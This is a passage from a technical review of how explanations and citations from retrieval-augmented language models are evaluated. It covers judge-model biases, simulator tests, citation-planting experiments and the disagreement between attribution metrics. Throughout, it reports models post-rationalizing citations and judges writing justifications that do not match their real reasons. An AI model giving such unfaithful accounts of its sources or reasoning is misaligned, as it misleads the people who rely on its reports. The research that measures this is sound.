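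The human assessors sometimes overlooked information in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one answer stated that Taylor Swift's first Hollywood romance was age-appropriate because both people were 19. The passage says this, but the assessor marked no support. In other cases, an assessor marked full support for a passage that contained none. The researchers suspect that the assessor was relying on memory.

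### Newer judges

The next year's evaluation used a different judge, GPT-OSS 120B. Upadhyay and colleagues compared it with human assessors on 17 topics, found a high rank correlation for whole systems, and call it a reliable surrogate at that level. The judge was more lenient than the assessors with almost every system, but the gap varied. One system's weighted recall, its average support score per sentence, rose from 0.78 under the assessors to 0.82 under the judge. Another's rose from 0.48 to 0.79, which moved it from 17th place to 6th, so individual systems can rank very differently under the two even when the overall correlation is high.

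Grading relevance was even harder. On a scale from 0 to 4 for whole passages, the best automatic submission matched the human label only 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* used GPT-5.1 to calculate Ragas scores. For the human check, two experts scored 50 answers. They agreed closely with each other, but 50 answers are too few to measure a judge's accuracy precisely. If a judge matched the experts on 45 of the 50, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

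The paper also compares GPT-5.1 with other judges. Replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the scores but not the ranking of the main RAG designs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 examples with the same instructions, and its scores correlated at only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's (kappa 0.35). So even with recent models, a score of 0.8 from one judge can't be compared with a score of 0.8 from another. The researchers therefore base their main claims on rankings.

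### How large the biases are

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors in the TREC 2024 data. With weights of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support, the average over all pairs judged from scratch is 0.53 for the assessors and 0.64 for GPT-4o. Most of the difference comes from pairs that GPT-4o labelled as partial support and the assessors labelled as no support.

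A preference for a model's own output is harder to measure, because a model that gives itself high scores may have written better answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore collected human scores for 5,364 answers by nine models and had the same models judge them. In simplified form, they fitted

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda_j \cdot \text{family},$$

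where $\tilde{S}$ is the score from judge $j$ and $S$ is the human score. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. In their illustration, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. Two answers with a human score of 0.5 then get 0.65 if the judge wrote them and 0.40 if it didn't.

The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by an amount comparable to 0.02, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than they deserved. An effect of 0.02 sounds negligible, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so it could change the order of two good models. The human scores were themselves noisy, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the estimates. (They suggest subtracting the estimated bias where human scores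 are available.)

A judge's bias toward its own text matters less when one model writes all the answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers, so a constant bias toward its own text would raise every design's score equally.

The order of two texts can affect a judge's choice between them. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) to compare pairs of summaries with the same content in different words. With a plain prompt, the models almost never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it. The position effect was strongest for Mistral-7B, equivalent to a 55:45 split between the two positions, and was about 51:49 for Gemma-2-9B. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results would cancel a consistent preference for one position.

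Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that language-model judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this effect practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for human scores. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries with redundant text, its chance of winning rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Both results can be right because naturally longer answers often contain more information, which people also reward, while padding adds none.

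Many judge prompts, including the one in Ragas, ask for a justification as well as a verdict. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether these justifications reflect the reasons for the verdict by adding labels that said whether a language model or an older program had written each summary. When a false label didn't change the verdict, the wording of the justification still leaned towards that label in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25 to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 10% for the other three models.

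In another test the judges saw the same two summaries twice, first with false labels and then with the true ones. With a plain prompt they changed their verdict 76 to 85% of the time. Requiring them to quote evidence before scoring reduced this to 5 to 22%. Listing criteria such as accuracy and fluency without requiring quotes hardly helped, and it made the effect of padding worse.

The paper gives no margins of error, and larger models may behave differently. It also reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between justifications with and without labels, on a scale where 0 means identical. This is hard to believe, because by the paper's formula it would require cosine similarities of about −0.5 to −0.6 between two texts about the same summaries. But the reversed verdicts don't depend on that formula, and they are reason enough not to treat a judge's justification as an account of how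 it reached its verdict.

### Predicting what the model will do

A language model can also help test an explanation without grading it. The model, called a simulator, reads the explanation and predicts what the system under study will do on a changed input. The researcher then runs the system on that input and checks the prediction.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used this method on programs that play Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools. They trained one program to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. For each explanation of a program's decision, the simulator writes five predictions, each consisting of an edit to the game and the action that should follow. The score is the share of predictions that match what the program does in the edited game.

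They also had a language model grade the explanations in the usual way. The table gives averages over 41 scenarios.

| How the explanation was produced | Informativeness grade | Fluency grade | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no explanation tools | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Language model with explanation tools | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| The same, with claims tested on the player | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.46 |

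The grades for the last two rows are nearly the same, although the predictions came true more than twice as often in the last one. Another version had the language model reflect on its draft and revise it without testing anything on the player. It scored 0.18, so the revision brought practically no improvement.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the third method's advantage, because that method tests its claims with the same kind of edits that the simulator uses. The comparison still shows that a good grade for the text can be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

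The same procedure would work for RAG. Suppose an explanation says that the model took the year 1931 from passages A and B. The simulator could make three predictions, and the results would depend on how the model actually works:

| Change to the prompt | Predicted answer | Model that doesn't know the year | Model that knows it but follows the passages | Model that ignores the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
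| Delete C | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Delete A and B | Not 1931 | No year | 1931 | 1931 |
| Change the year to 1941 in A and B | 1941 | 1941 | 1941 | 1931 |
| Correct predictions | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

An LLM judge would give the same verdict in all three columns because the original answer is the same. A removal test can identify the first model but can't distinguish the other two. The prediction about 1941 can, so simulation comes closer to measuring faithfulness. But simulation tests only behaviour, so two different accounts of the model's internal computation can get the same score if they lead to the same predictions.

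### What the simulator already knows

The first prediction in the footbridge example is correct for every model. A simulator could make it without any explanation, because passage C contains no date and deleting it is unlikely to change the year in the answer. Predictions like this raise the score of even a worthless explanation.

Kim and colleagues encountered this problem with three standard datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending. The simulator had to predict whether an edit would raise or lower a classifier's estimated probability, so random guessing would score 0.5. Explanations by a language model without explanation tools scored 0.74, the highest of any method. The model could write from general knowledge that high glucose goes with diabetes, and the classifier had learned the same pattern.

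To check this, the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. The score for explanations based on general knowledge fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text. The score for the method that tested its claims on the classifier barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71. Crafter is less vulnerable because the three players can act differently in the same situation, so knowing the game isn't enough.

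In RAG the risk is greatest for well-known facts. If the question is about the capital of Germany and the edit deletes the only passage that mentions Berlin, a simulator will probably predict "Berlin" whatever the explanation says. A simple control is to have the simulator make the same predictions without the explanation, and to count only the improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

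If the simulator gets 80% right with the explanation and 75% right without it, the explanation contributed only five points.

Kim and colleagues derive the edits from each explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims can get an easier test than one that describes the model's behaviour in detail. They suggest also testing every explanation on the same set of edits. For the footbridge, that set could include deleting each passage, deleting A and B together, and changing the year in one or both of them.

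## Citations that are supported but were not used

In case 2 of the footbridge example, the model may remember the year and then cite passage A because A gives the same year. A careful reader or an LLM judge will correctly conclude that A supports the answer, but neither can detect this post-rationalization, since the text would be the same if the model had taken the year from A.

A judge who compares an answer with its cited passage can detect post-rationalization only when the passage doesn't support the answer. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that knows the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. A judge would reject that citation because the document doesn't say that Berlin is the capital. But if the model answered from memory and then found a passage that does say so, the judge would accept the citation even though the model hadn't used the passage.

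### What makes a citation faithful

The 2024 definition of a faithful citation required the retrieved document to support the statement and causally influence it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) applies both conditions to the claim the cited words stand for, because the words themselves can be so short that it is unclear what supporting them would mean. In one answer, the cited words are just "Carl Weathers", and the claim is that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

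Causal influence is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues propose two consequences that a faithful citation should have:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer in another way.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

They tested the second. The first is harder to test because a citation could be faithful even if the answer doesn't change, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it had reached the answer differently.

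### The planting test

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, and was given five Wikipedia passages for each. Command R+ first writes an answer without citations and then a second version with them, so it could easily post-rationalize by citing passages that match what it has already written.

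Wallat and colleagues appended a short cited phrase from an answer to a different passage, then ran the model again to check whether it cited the altered passage for that phrase. In the Apollo Creed example, the altered passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. It broke off in the middle of a sentence by Nixon and ended with the words "Carl Weathers". The model had originally cited passages 1 and 2 for the name, and it now cited the Nixon passage as well.

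They planted phrases in three kinds of passage and discarded the cases where the phrase did not reappear in the new answer:

| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Already cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

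In the test, the model cited up to 57% of the planted passages. The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which the test doesn't measure. In the Apollo Creed example, the two original citations stayed where they were and may well have been faithful.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages could have supplied the answer. The model produced the original phrase in 14 to 21% of cases when it received only the planted passage, and in 30 to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited. So most planted passages probably did not contain the claim. The check is rough because the model produced the phrase less than half the time even with the original sources, and it could have answered from memory in any of these runs.

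### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the baseline, and on three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. All the models received the same five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The planted text was the sentence's four-word run with the most characters.

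Allowing only one citation makes this test stricter, because the planted passage has to replace the original source instead of being cited alongside it. In one case, the baseline model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave nearly the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

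When the words were planted in a retrieved but uncited passage, the baseline model's citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of the cited sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences lowers the rate.

These figures are far below 57%, but the two studies found similar rates for random passages, 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for the Qwen baseline on Natural Questions. Discarding cases explains part of the gap for related passages, since 273 citations out of all 702 tests would be only 39%, assuming the discarded cases contained none. The limit of one citation probably explains much of the rest, although the models also differ.

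The new study's main improvement is a control run with the same prompt but without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words not planted}).$$

For uncited passages, the second term is zero by construction. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and with greedy decoding the model then repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. Random passages needed control runs because the researchers had also swapped in a passage from another question. Without the planted words, the models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs. The rates for both kinds of passage therefore still hold after the control.

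Passages that the model had already cited for another sentence are a different story. If any citation in the new answer counts, the baseline model cited the planted passage in 79 to 90% of cases, which looks like rampant post-rationalization. But the model had cited every one of these passages before anyone planted anything, because that was how the researchers selected them. The control rate is 100%:

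| Dataset | Cited anywhere, words planted | Cited anywhere, control | Effect, cited anywhere | Effect, cited for the matching sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points | +13.0 points |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 points | +13.0 points |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 points | +19.7 points |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 points | +10.6 points |

Planting the words made a citation anywhere in the answer less likely. The expected increase appears only in the last column, which counts citations for the sentence that supplied the words. Only RAGTruth has enough questions to estimate it reliably. This doesn't directly contradict the 55% for Command R+, since Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the planted phrase. However, they had no control, so some of those citations might have appeared in a second run even without planting.

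### Does training for correct answers help?

The three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) had learned by reinforcement learning, mainly from rewards for correct final answers. This brought no large improvement in citations. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in uncited passages, the agents' rates differed from the baseline's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The only statistically significant difference was for R-Search on RAGTruth, and it was three points worse. This is what one would expect from the reward, since an agent that answers correctly and cites the wrong passage loses nothing. (The agents normally run their own searches, which the test didn't allow, so their citations might behave differently in ordinary use.)

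A reward can also target the citations themselves. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score the cited sentences $E$ for a statement $r$ by comparing two shortened contexts, one with only $E$ and one with everything except $E$:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

In case 1 of the footbridge example, suppose the answer has a probability of 0.98 whenever A or B is present and 0.01 otherwise. The rewards are then in a sensible order: about 4.6 for citing A and B together, 0 for citing A alone (because B can replace it), and about −4.6 for citing D. In case 2 the probability hardly depends on the passages, so the reward is about 0 for every citation and does little to discourage post-rationalization. SelfCite improved a standard citation score by up to 5.3 points, but GPT-4o calculated that score by grading support, so the gain doesn't show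 that the citations became more faithful.

*Did the Model Use That?* describes a training method that also teaches models when to name no source. The researchers remove a piece of information and have the model answer four more times. If the model originally gave the answer that the piece suggested, the piece counts as influential when the model repeats that answer at most once, and as not influential when it repeats it at least three times. Two repeats are inconclusive. The researchers then correct the model's statement about what it relied on so that it matches the result, and train the model on the corrected version.

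Before any such training, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions, where guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it mattered and in 65% of those where it didn't. Training raised the scores of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Models can therefore be trained to make accurate statements about their sources, at least as measured by a removal test, which can't detect that a model used a passage if the model could also have answered from memory.

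### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. The planting test supports a narrower conclusion, that the choice of citation is sensitive to wording. A model's answer and its citation can come about in different ways, and the test mainly concerns the citation. Suppose a researcher appends "opened in 1931" to passage D, the one about cheese:

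| Source of the year | How the model picks its citation | Is the original citation of A faithful? | Can the citation move to D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | By matching words | Yes | Yes |
| Passage A | By checking support | Yes | No |
| Memory | By matching words | No | Yes |
| Memory | By checking support | No | No |

The 14% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations, because a citation can change even though the original was faithful (first row) and can stay the same when the original was post-rationalized (last row). In the Heath Ledger example, the second citation is clearly poor, but the model may still have taken the name from the article it cited the first time.

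The planted words also change the evidence. If the researcher appends "opened in 1931" to passage C, which describes the bridge's ironwork and designer, C now appears to give the opening date, and a model that checks for support might reasonably cite it. This could partly explain why planting worked better in related passages than in random ones, for Command R+ and for the Qwen baseline on all four datasets. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the planted passage could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check any of the moved citations by hand. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test depends on the insertion not changing how the model produces its answer.

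Evidence from inside a model makes word matching more plausible. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed how likely the model was to start a citation rather than end the sentence. The result depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital, also appeared in the document. The values at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among those that had the largest effects.

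This suggests that the model's decision about whether to cite is partly separate from how it finds the answer. But the irrelevant documents were similar sentences about other things, so comparing names was also a reliable way to judge relevance. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

### What a stronger test would vary

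A better planting test would vary the meaning of the planted text as well as its words. A researcher could append four different endings to passage D, each in a separate run:

- "opened in 1931", which repeats the words without naming the bridge;
- "The bridge opened in 1931", which really does support the answer;
- "The bridge did not open in 1931", which contradicts it;
- an unrelated phrase of the same length.

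A model that checks support should cite D only after the second ending, while one that matches words may also cite it after the first and third. The last ending tests whether adding text changes the citation regardless of content. The position of the added text should also vary, because Khan and Bhuyan always inserted the words at the end of the passage, where they may be especially noticeable.

Layout can affect citations even when the facts stay the same. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) chose pairs of search results that supported the same fact and had a language model rewrite one of them, either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, but it was not clearly more likely to be cited at all. When they repeated 120 runs with nothing changed, the decision whether to cite the document flipped in 15% of them.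 A planting test on a model that samples its answers therefore also needs several unedited runs.

None of these changes would show where the answer came from. To find that out, the researcher has to change the evidence for the answer itself, as with the change from 1931 to 1941 in both A and B. If the model still answers "1931" and cites A, the citation is unsupported as well as unfaithful, so this time a reader could see that something was wrong.

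## How the choice of measure changes which explanation method wins

Few published comparisons of explanation methods change the evidence in this way. Most researchers test explanations by removing text, comparing the explanations with relevance labels or asking a language model to grade them, and the same methods can rank differently on each test.

### Three methods on four passages

The footbridge example is small enough to show this by hand with three methods: exact Shapley values, leave-one-out, and answer-to-passage matching. The matching method uses the similarities given earlier, which are highest for A and B. Each method selects its two highest-scored passages, breaking ties at random. Precision is the share of those two that people marked as relevant, assuming they marked A and B. The drop is 1 if deleting the two selected passages stops the model from answering "1931", and 0 otherwise.

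| Method | Precision, case 1 | Drop, case 1 | Precision, case 2 | Drop, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Answer-to-passage matching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |

In case 1, where the model doesn't know the year, Shapley and matching both select A and B. Leave-one-out again gives all four passages the same score, so it selects two at random, and on average one of them is relevant.

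In case 2 the removal test can't separate the methods, because the model gives the year whichever passages are deleted. Matching scores highest against the human labels. It still picks A and B, because it compares only the texts, and those haven't changed. Shapley now gives every passage zero, so it has to pick two at random and its expected precision falls to one half. The zeros are correct, at least in the sense that the model would have written "1931" without any of the passages. Shapley loses points because the test requires two passages and doesn't allow "none" as an answer.

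Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of both cases. Average precision is then 1 for matching, 0.75 for Shapley and 0.5 for leave-one-out. The average drop is 0.5 for both matching and Shapley, and 1/12 for leave-one-out. Shapley does not beat matching on either measure, although matching gives the same scores whether or not the model needed the passages.

A different check compares the sum of each method's scores with the effect of deleting all four passages, which is 1 in case 1 and 0 in case 2. Shapley's totals are 1 and 0, leave-one-out's are 0 and 0, and the normalised shares from matching add up to 1 in both cases. Shapley wins on this check, but the result is guaranteed because Shapley values add up to the total effect by definition.

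### Home advantage in MExGen

MExGen is useful for studying this problem because researchers can change the measure without changing the rest of the method. It first scores whole sentences, then splits the few most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. Its C-LIME variant deletes a few pieces of text at a time, turns each new output into a number, and fits a linear model to the results. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared six ways to compute that number. One is the log-probability of the original output. The other five need only the text: embedding similarity, BERTScore, BARTScore, a close variant of BARTScore, and an entailment model.

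They explained 1,000 news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, with each of the six. Then they deleted the highest-scored text, up to 20% of each article, and graded the effect with log-probability, BERTScore and the BARTScore variant in turn. An explanation usually did best when the grading measure was also the one that had built it. Explanations built from log-probabilities did well under all three, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend them whenever the probabilities are available. Among the text measures, BERTScore was the best substitute. (An earlier version from 2024, with only 100 articles, reported the home advantage for log-probability and BARTScore but not for BERTScore.)

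The rankings of the text differ a good deal depending on the measure, even before anyone grades them. The rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.95 between any two of the text measures, but only 0.43 to 0.58 between log-probability and a text measure. The five text measures aren't independent, though. The 0.95 correlation is between BARTScore and its variant, which used the same auxiliary model in the 2024 experiments.

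The CAMAB experiments used BERTScore only to grade explanations, not to build them, and its ranking of the methods mostly matched the one from log-probability. This is consistent with the idea that much of the disagreement in MExGen comes from how the explanations were built rather than how they were graded.

Explanations may score better when graded by the measure used to build them, which also complicates comparisons with models' explanations of their own outputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked Granite-3.3-8B to rank the parts of each article by their importance to its own summary. They scored each ranking by the area under the curve that shows how much the output changes as more text is removed. When log-probability was used both to build and to grade MExGen's explanations, C-LIME scored 18.9 and the model's own ranking scored 9.5. When BARTScore was used for both, the scores were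 15.4 and 12.4. The size of MExGen's lead depends on the measure, and some of the lead may come from using the same measure for building and grading, since the model's own ranking was not built with either measure.

Small leads can also reverse when the measure stays the same. PartitionSHAP, an algorithm from the SHAP software library, gives one score to each span of text. In the 2024 version, C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP by 31.7 to 30.7 on CNN/DailyMail articles with Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model. In the 2025 version, which used 500 articles instead of 100 and a slightly different procedure, PartitionSHAP won by 33.2 to 32.1.

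All of these models are older, and the full cross-comparison of measures used only DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, which each have fewer than a billion parameters, so the pattern may be different for current models.

### What 88 practitioners perceived

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran a survey, which favoured BERTScore. They recruited 96 people at a large technology company who described themselves as machine-learning practitioners using language models, and kept the answers of 88. Participants saw a news article, DistilBART's summary of it and two sets of coloured highlights, and chose the set that better explained how the model had generated the summary. Of these participants, 57% chose the BERTScore highlights, 35% chose the log-probability highlights and the rest saw no difference. When asked which set they preferred, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% chose log-probability.

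Each participant made this comparison twice, with a different algorithm each time, so the 176 answers may not be independent. The reported confidence interval for the 57%, from 50 to 65%, matches what 176 independent answers would give, so it is probably somewhat too narrow. But of the answers that expressed a preference, 62% favored BERTScore, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants' views of the algorithms are even harder to reconcile with the removal tests. On the same model and dataset, L-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from deletions near each piece of text, scored 13.8 on the area measure, C-LIME 13.6 and PartitionSHAP only 9.4. Participants rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP and could not reliably tell C-LIME from PartitionSHAP. L-SHAP finished last, behind PartitionSHAP, although that gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The survey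 comes close to reversing the automated results for these three algorithms, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that it corroborates them.

The survey can't show which explanations are more faithful, because the participants, like the users who rated RAG-Ex, couldn't check an explanation against the model. The participants didn't see what DistilBART wrote without the highlighted text in its input, and experience with language models doesn't make that much easier to guess. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perception, which may differ from fidelity.

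One possible reason for the preference is that BERTScore responds to changes in the summary's text, so its highlights may be easier to match with what the summary says. Log-probability also responds when a deletion makes the model less confident but leaves the output unchanged, which a reader can't see. In case 2 of the footbridge example, a participant would surely prefer highlights on A and B to no highlights, even though the model didn't need either passage.

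The two kinds of explanation also measure slightly different things. Log-probability measures how much a piece of text mattered to one exact wording, while BERTScore measures how much it mattered to the content of whatever the model writes next, so they can disagree without either being wrong. The best evidence for log-probability is that its explanations also did well when scored with BERTScore, even though they weren't built using that measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude from the survey that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. That may be true of user satisfaction, but the survey doesn't show it for faithfulness.

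### Accuracy and consistency

Trinh and colleagues studied the move from case 1 to case 2 directly, by adding knowledge to models. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six segments of text. Three segments came from documents they then used to fine-tune the models, and three came from documents they left out of the fine-tuning. When the prompt contained no segments, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3.

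The comparison covers four explanation methods. ContextCite is the random-removal method described earlier, and AttriBoT is the leave-one-out method. TracLLM repeatedly halves the text and keeps the parts that matter most. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the segments.

Their score for task accuracy, the base-model context attribution score (BCS), uses the model before fine-tuning. Write $a$ for the share of questions that the model gets right with a given set of segments:

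$$U = \frac{a(\text{top } k \text{ only}) - a(\text{none})}{a(\text{all}) - a(\text{none})}, \qquad I = \frac{a(\text{all}) - a(\text{all but top } k)}{a(\text{all}) - a(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{BCS} = \sqrt{U \cdot I}$$

$U$ measures how much of the full text's benefit the top $k$ segments provide alone, and $I$ measures how much is lost without them. They correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with accuracy in place of probability. In case 1 of the footbridge example, naming A and B gives a BCS of 1. With $k = 1, naming A gives 0, because B still supplies the year. This score therefore has the same problem with duplicates as other removal tests. It also depends on the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a passage that misled the model gets no credit for influencing it.

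The consistency score (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the segments before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{CAC} = (1 - \rho) \sum_{d \geq 1} \rho^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|\text{top } d \text{ before} \,\cap\, \text{top } d \text{ after}|}{d}, \qquad \rho = 0.5$$

Half the weight goes to whether the top segment is the same, a quarter to the overlap of the top two, and so on. Trinh and colleagues define an attribution preservation score (APS) as the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC.

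These are the results for Qwen3 32B, the largest model, next to its top-1 drop and linear datamodeling score (LDS) on TyDi QA:

| Method | Top-1 drop, TyDi QA | LDS, TyDi QA | BCS (k = 1), cybersecurity | CAC, cybersecurity | APS (k = 1), cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 40.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| AttriBoT | 41.1 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| TracLLM | 19.6 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
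| TokenShapley | 6.5 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

TracLLM ranks third on the likelihood measures, first on BCS and last on consistency. Across the three models and three values of $k$, it has the highest BCS in seven of nine settings. The order on the combined score, APS, is less stable. With $k = 3$ on the same model, all four methods score between 0.45 and 0.47.

Consistency was between 0.34 and 0.56 for all methods and models. Two unrelated rankings of six segments would score a little over 0.3 by this formula, so at the low end the rankings before and after fine-tuning were almost unrelated.

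Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a segment that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same facts. It does, but if fine-tuning makes the model rely less on the segment, a faithful explanation should change. In the footbridge example, Shapley values go from one half each for A and B to zero for everything, which lowers their consistency. Answer-to-passage matching gives the same ranking in both cases, so it gets the maximum consistency, and it would also get a perfect BCS with $k = 2$. The combined score would therefore rank answer-to-passage matching first, even though it is the only method that never uses the model.

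### Different measures on different data

The measure and the data change together in the table, so the changes in rank can't be attributed to the measure alone. Trinh and colleagues calculated BCS, CAC and APS on the cybersecurity questions, and the top-k drop and LDS on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail, with MS MARCO and Natural Questions in an appendix.

Their own results show how much the data can matter, even with the same model and measure. With Qwen3 8B, TokenShapley had a larger top-3 drop than ContextCite on TyDi QA (113.9 against 107.9) but a much smaller one on HotpotQA (9.9 against 81.7).

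*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* gives a more systematic example, although it ranks measures of support and not explanation methods. It tests eight automatic measures against human labels. The rank correlation between a dataset of short claims and one of long answers was −0.64, so about 23 of the 28 pairs of measures ranked in the opposite order. An entailment model was best on the short claims, with an AUROC of 0.90, but close to guessing on the long answers, with 0.53. BERTScore reached 0.91 on the long answers. On a new dataset, the measure with the best average on the other datasets scored 0.172 AUROC below the best measure for that dataset. Always using the same purpose-built checker reduced that gap to 0.044.

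Each set of results also gives reasons for caution. On Llama 3 8B, every value of $U$ and $I$ is a multiple of one eighth for three of the four methods. This suggests that the segments improved accuracy by only a small amount, and dividing by that amount makes the scores unstable. In the likelihood results, ContextCite has a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT on TyDi QA with the same model, 64.2 against 38.9. No method can have a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out, so the difference must come from AttriBoT's approximations or from how the researchers ran the methods.

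Trinh and colleagues make a strong case that the likelihood measures favour the methods they resemble. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop in 12 of them. But BCS may likewise favour TracLLM, which scores a segment by the larger of two effects, that of adding it to an empty prompt and that of deleting it from the full one, with deletion given double weight. These effects are likelihood versions of $U$ and $I$. Calculating the top-k drop and LDS on the cybersecurity questions as well would at least remove the difference in data.

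### Attributions built from a judge's scores

The same problem can arise with LLM judges. *MaxShapley* presents a method for dividing credit, and perhaps money, among the sources of an AI search answer. One language model splits the displayed answer into key points and scores from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. A selection of sources $S$ is then worth

$$U(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} v_{ij},$$

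where $v_{ij}$ is the support that source $i$ gives to point $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that point. In other words, each point counts for as much as its best source in the selection. The credits are the Shapley values of this function, and sorting the scores is enough to calculate them exactly.

Suppose the only key point is that the bridge opened in 1931, and the model gives A a score of 1, B 0.7 (because it mentions the opening only in passing), C 0.3 and D 0. A, B and C all score at least 0.3, so they split the first 0.3 equally and get 0.1 each. A and B split the next 0.4, which adds 0.2 to each. The last 0.3 goes to A alone. The total credits are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D.

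The calculation takes little compute because it never runs the answering model again. For the same reason, the credits are the same in case 1 and case 2, so MaxShapley measures how well each source supports the answer but can't detect whether the model used it.

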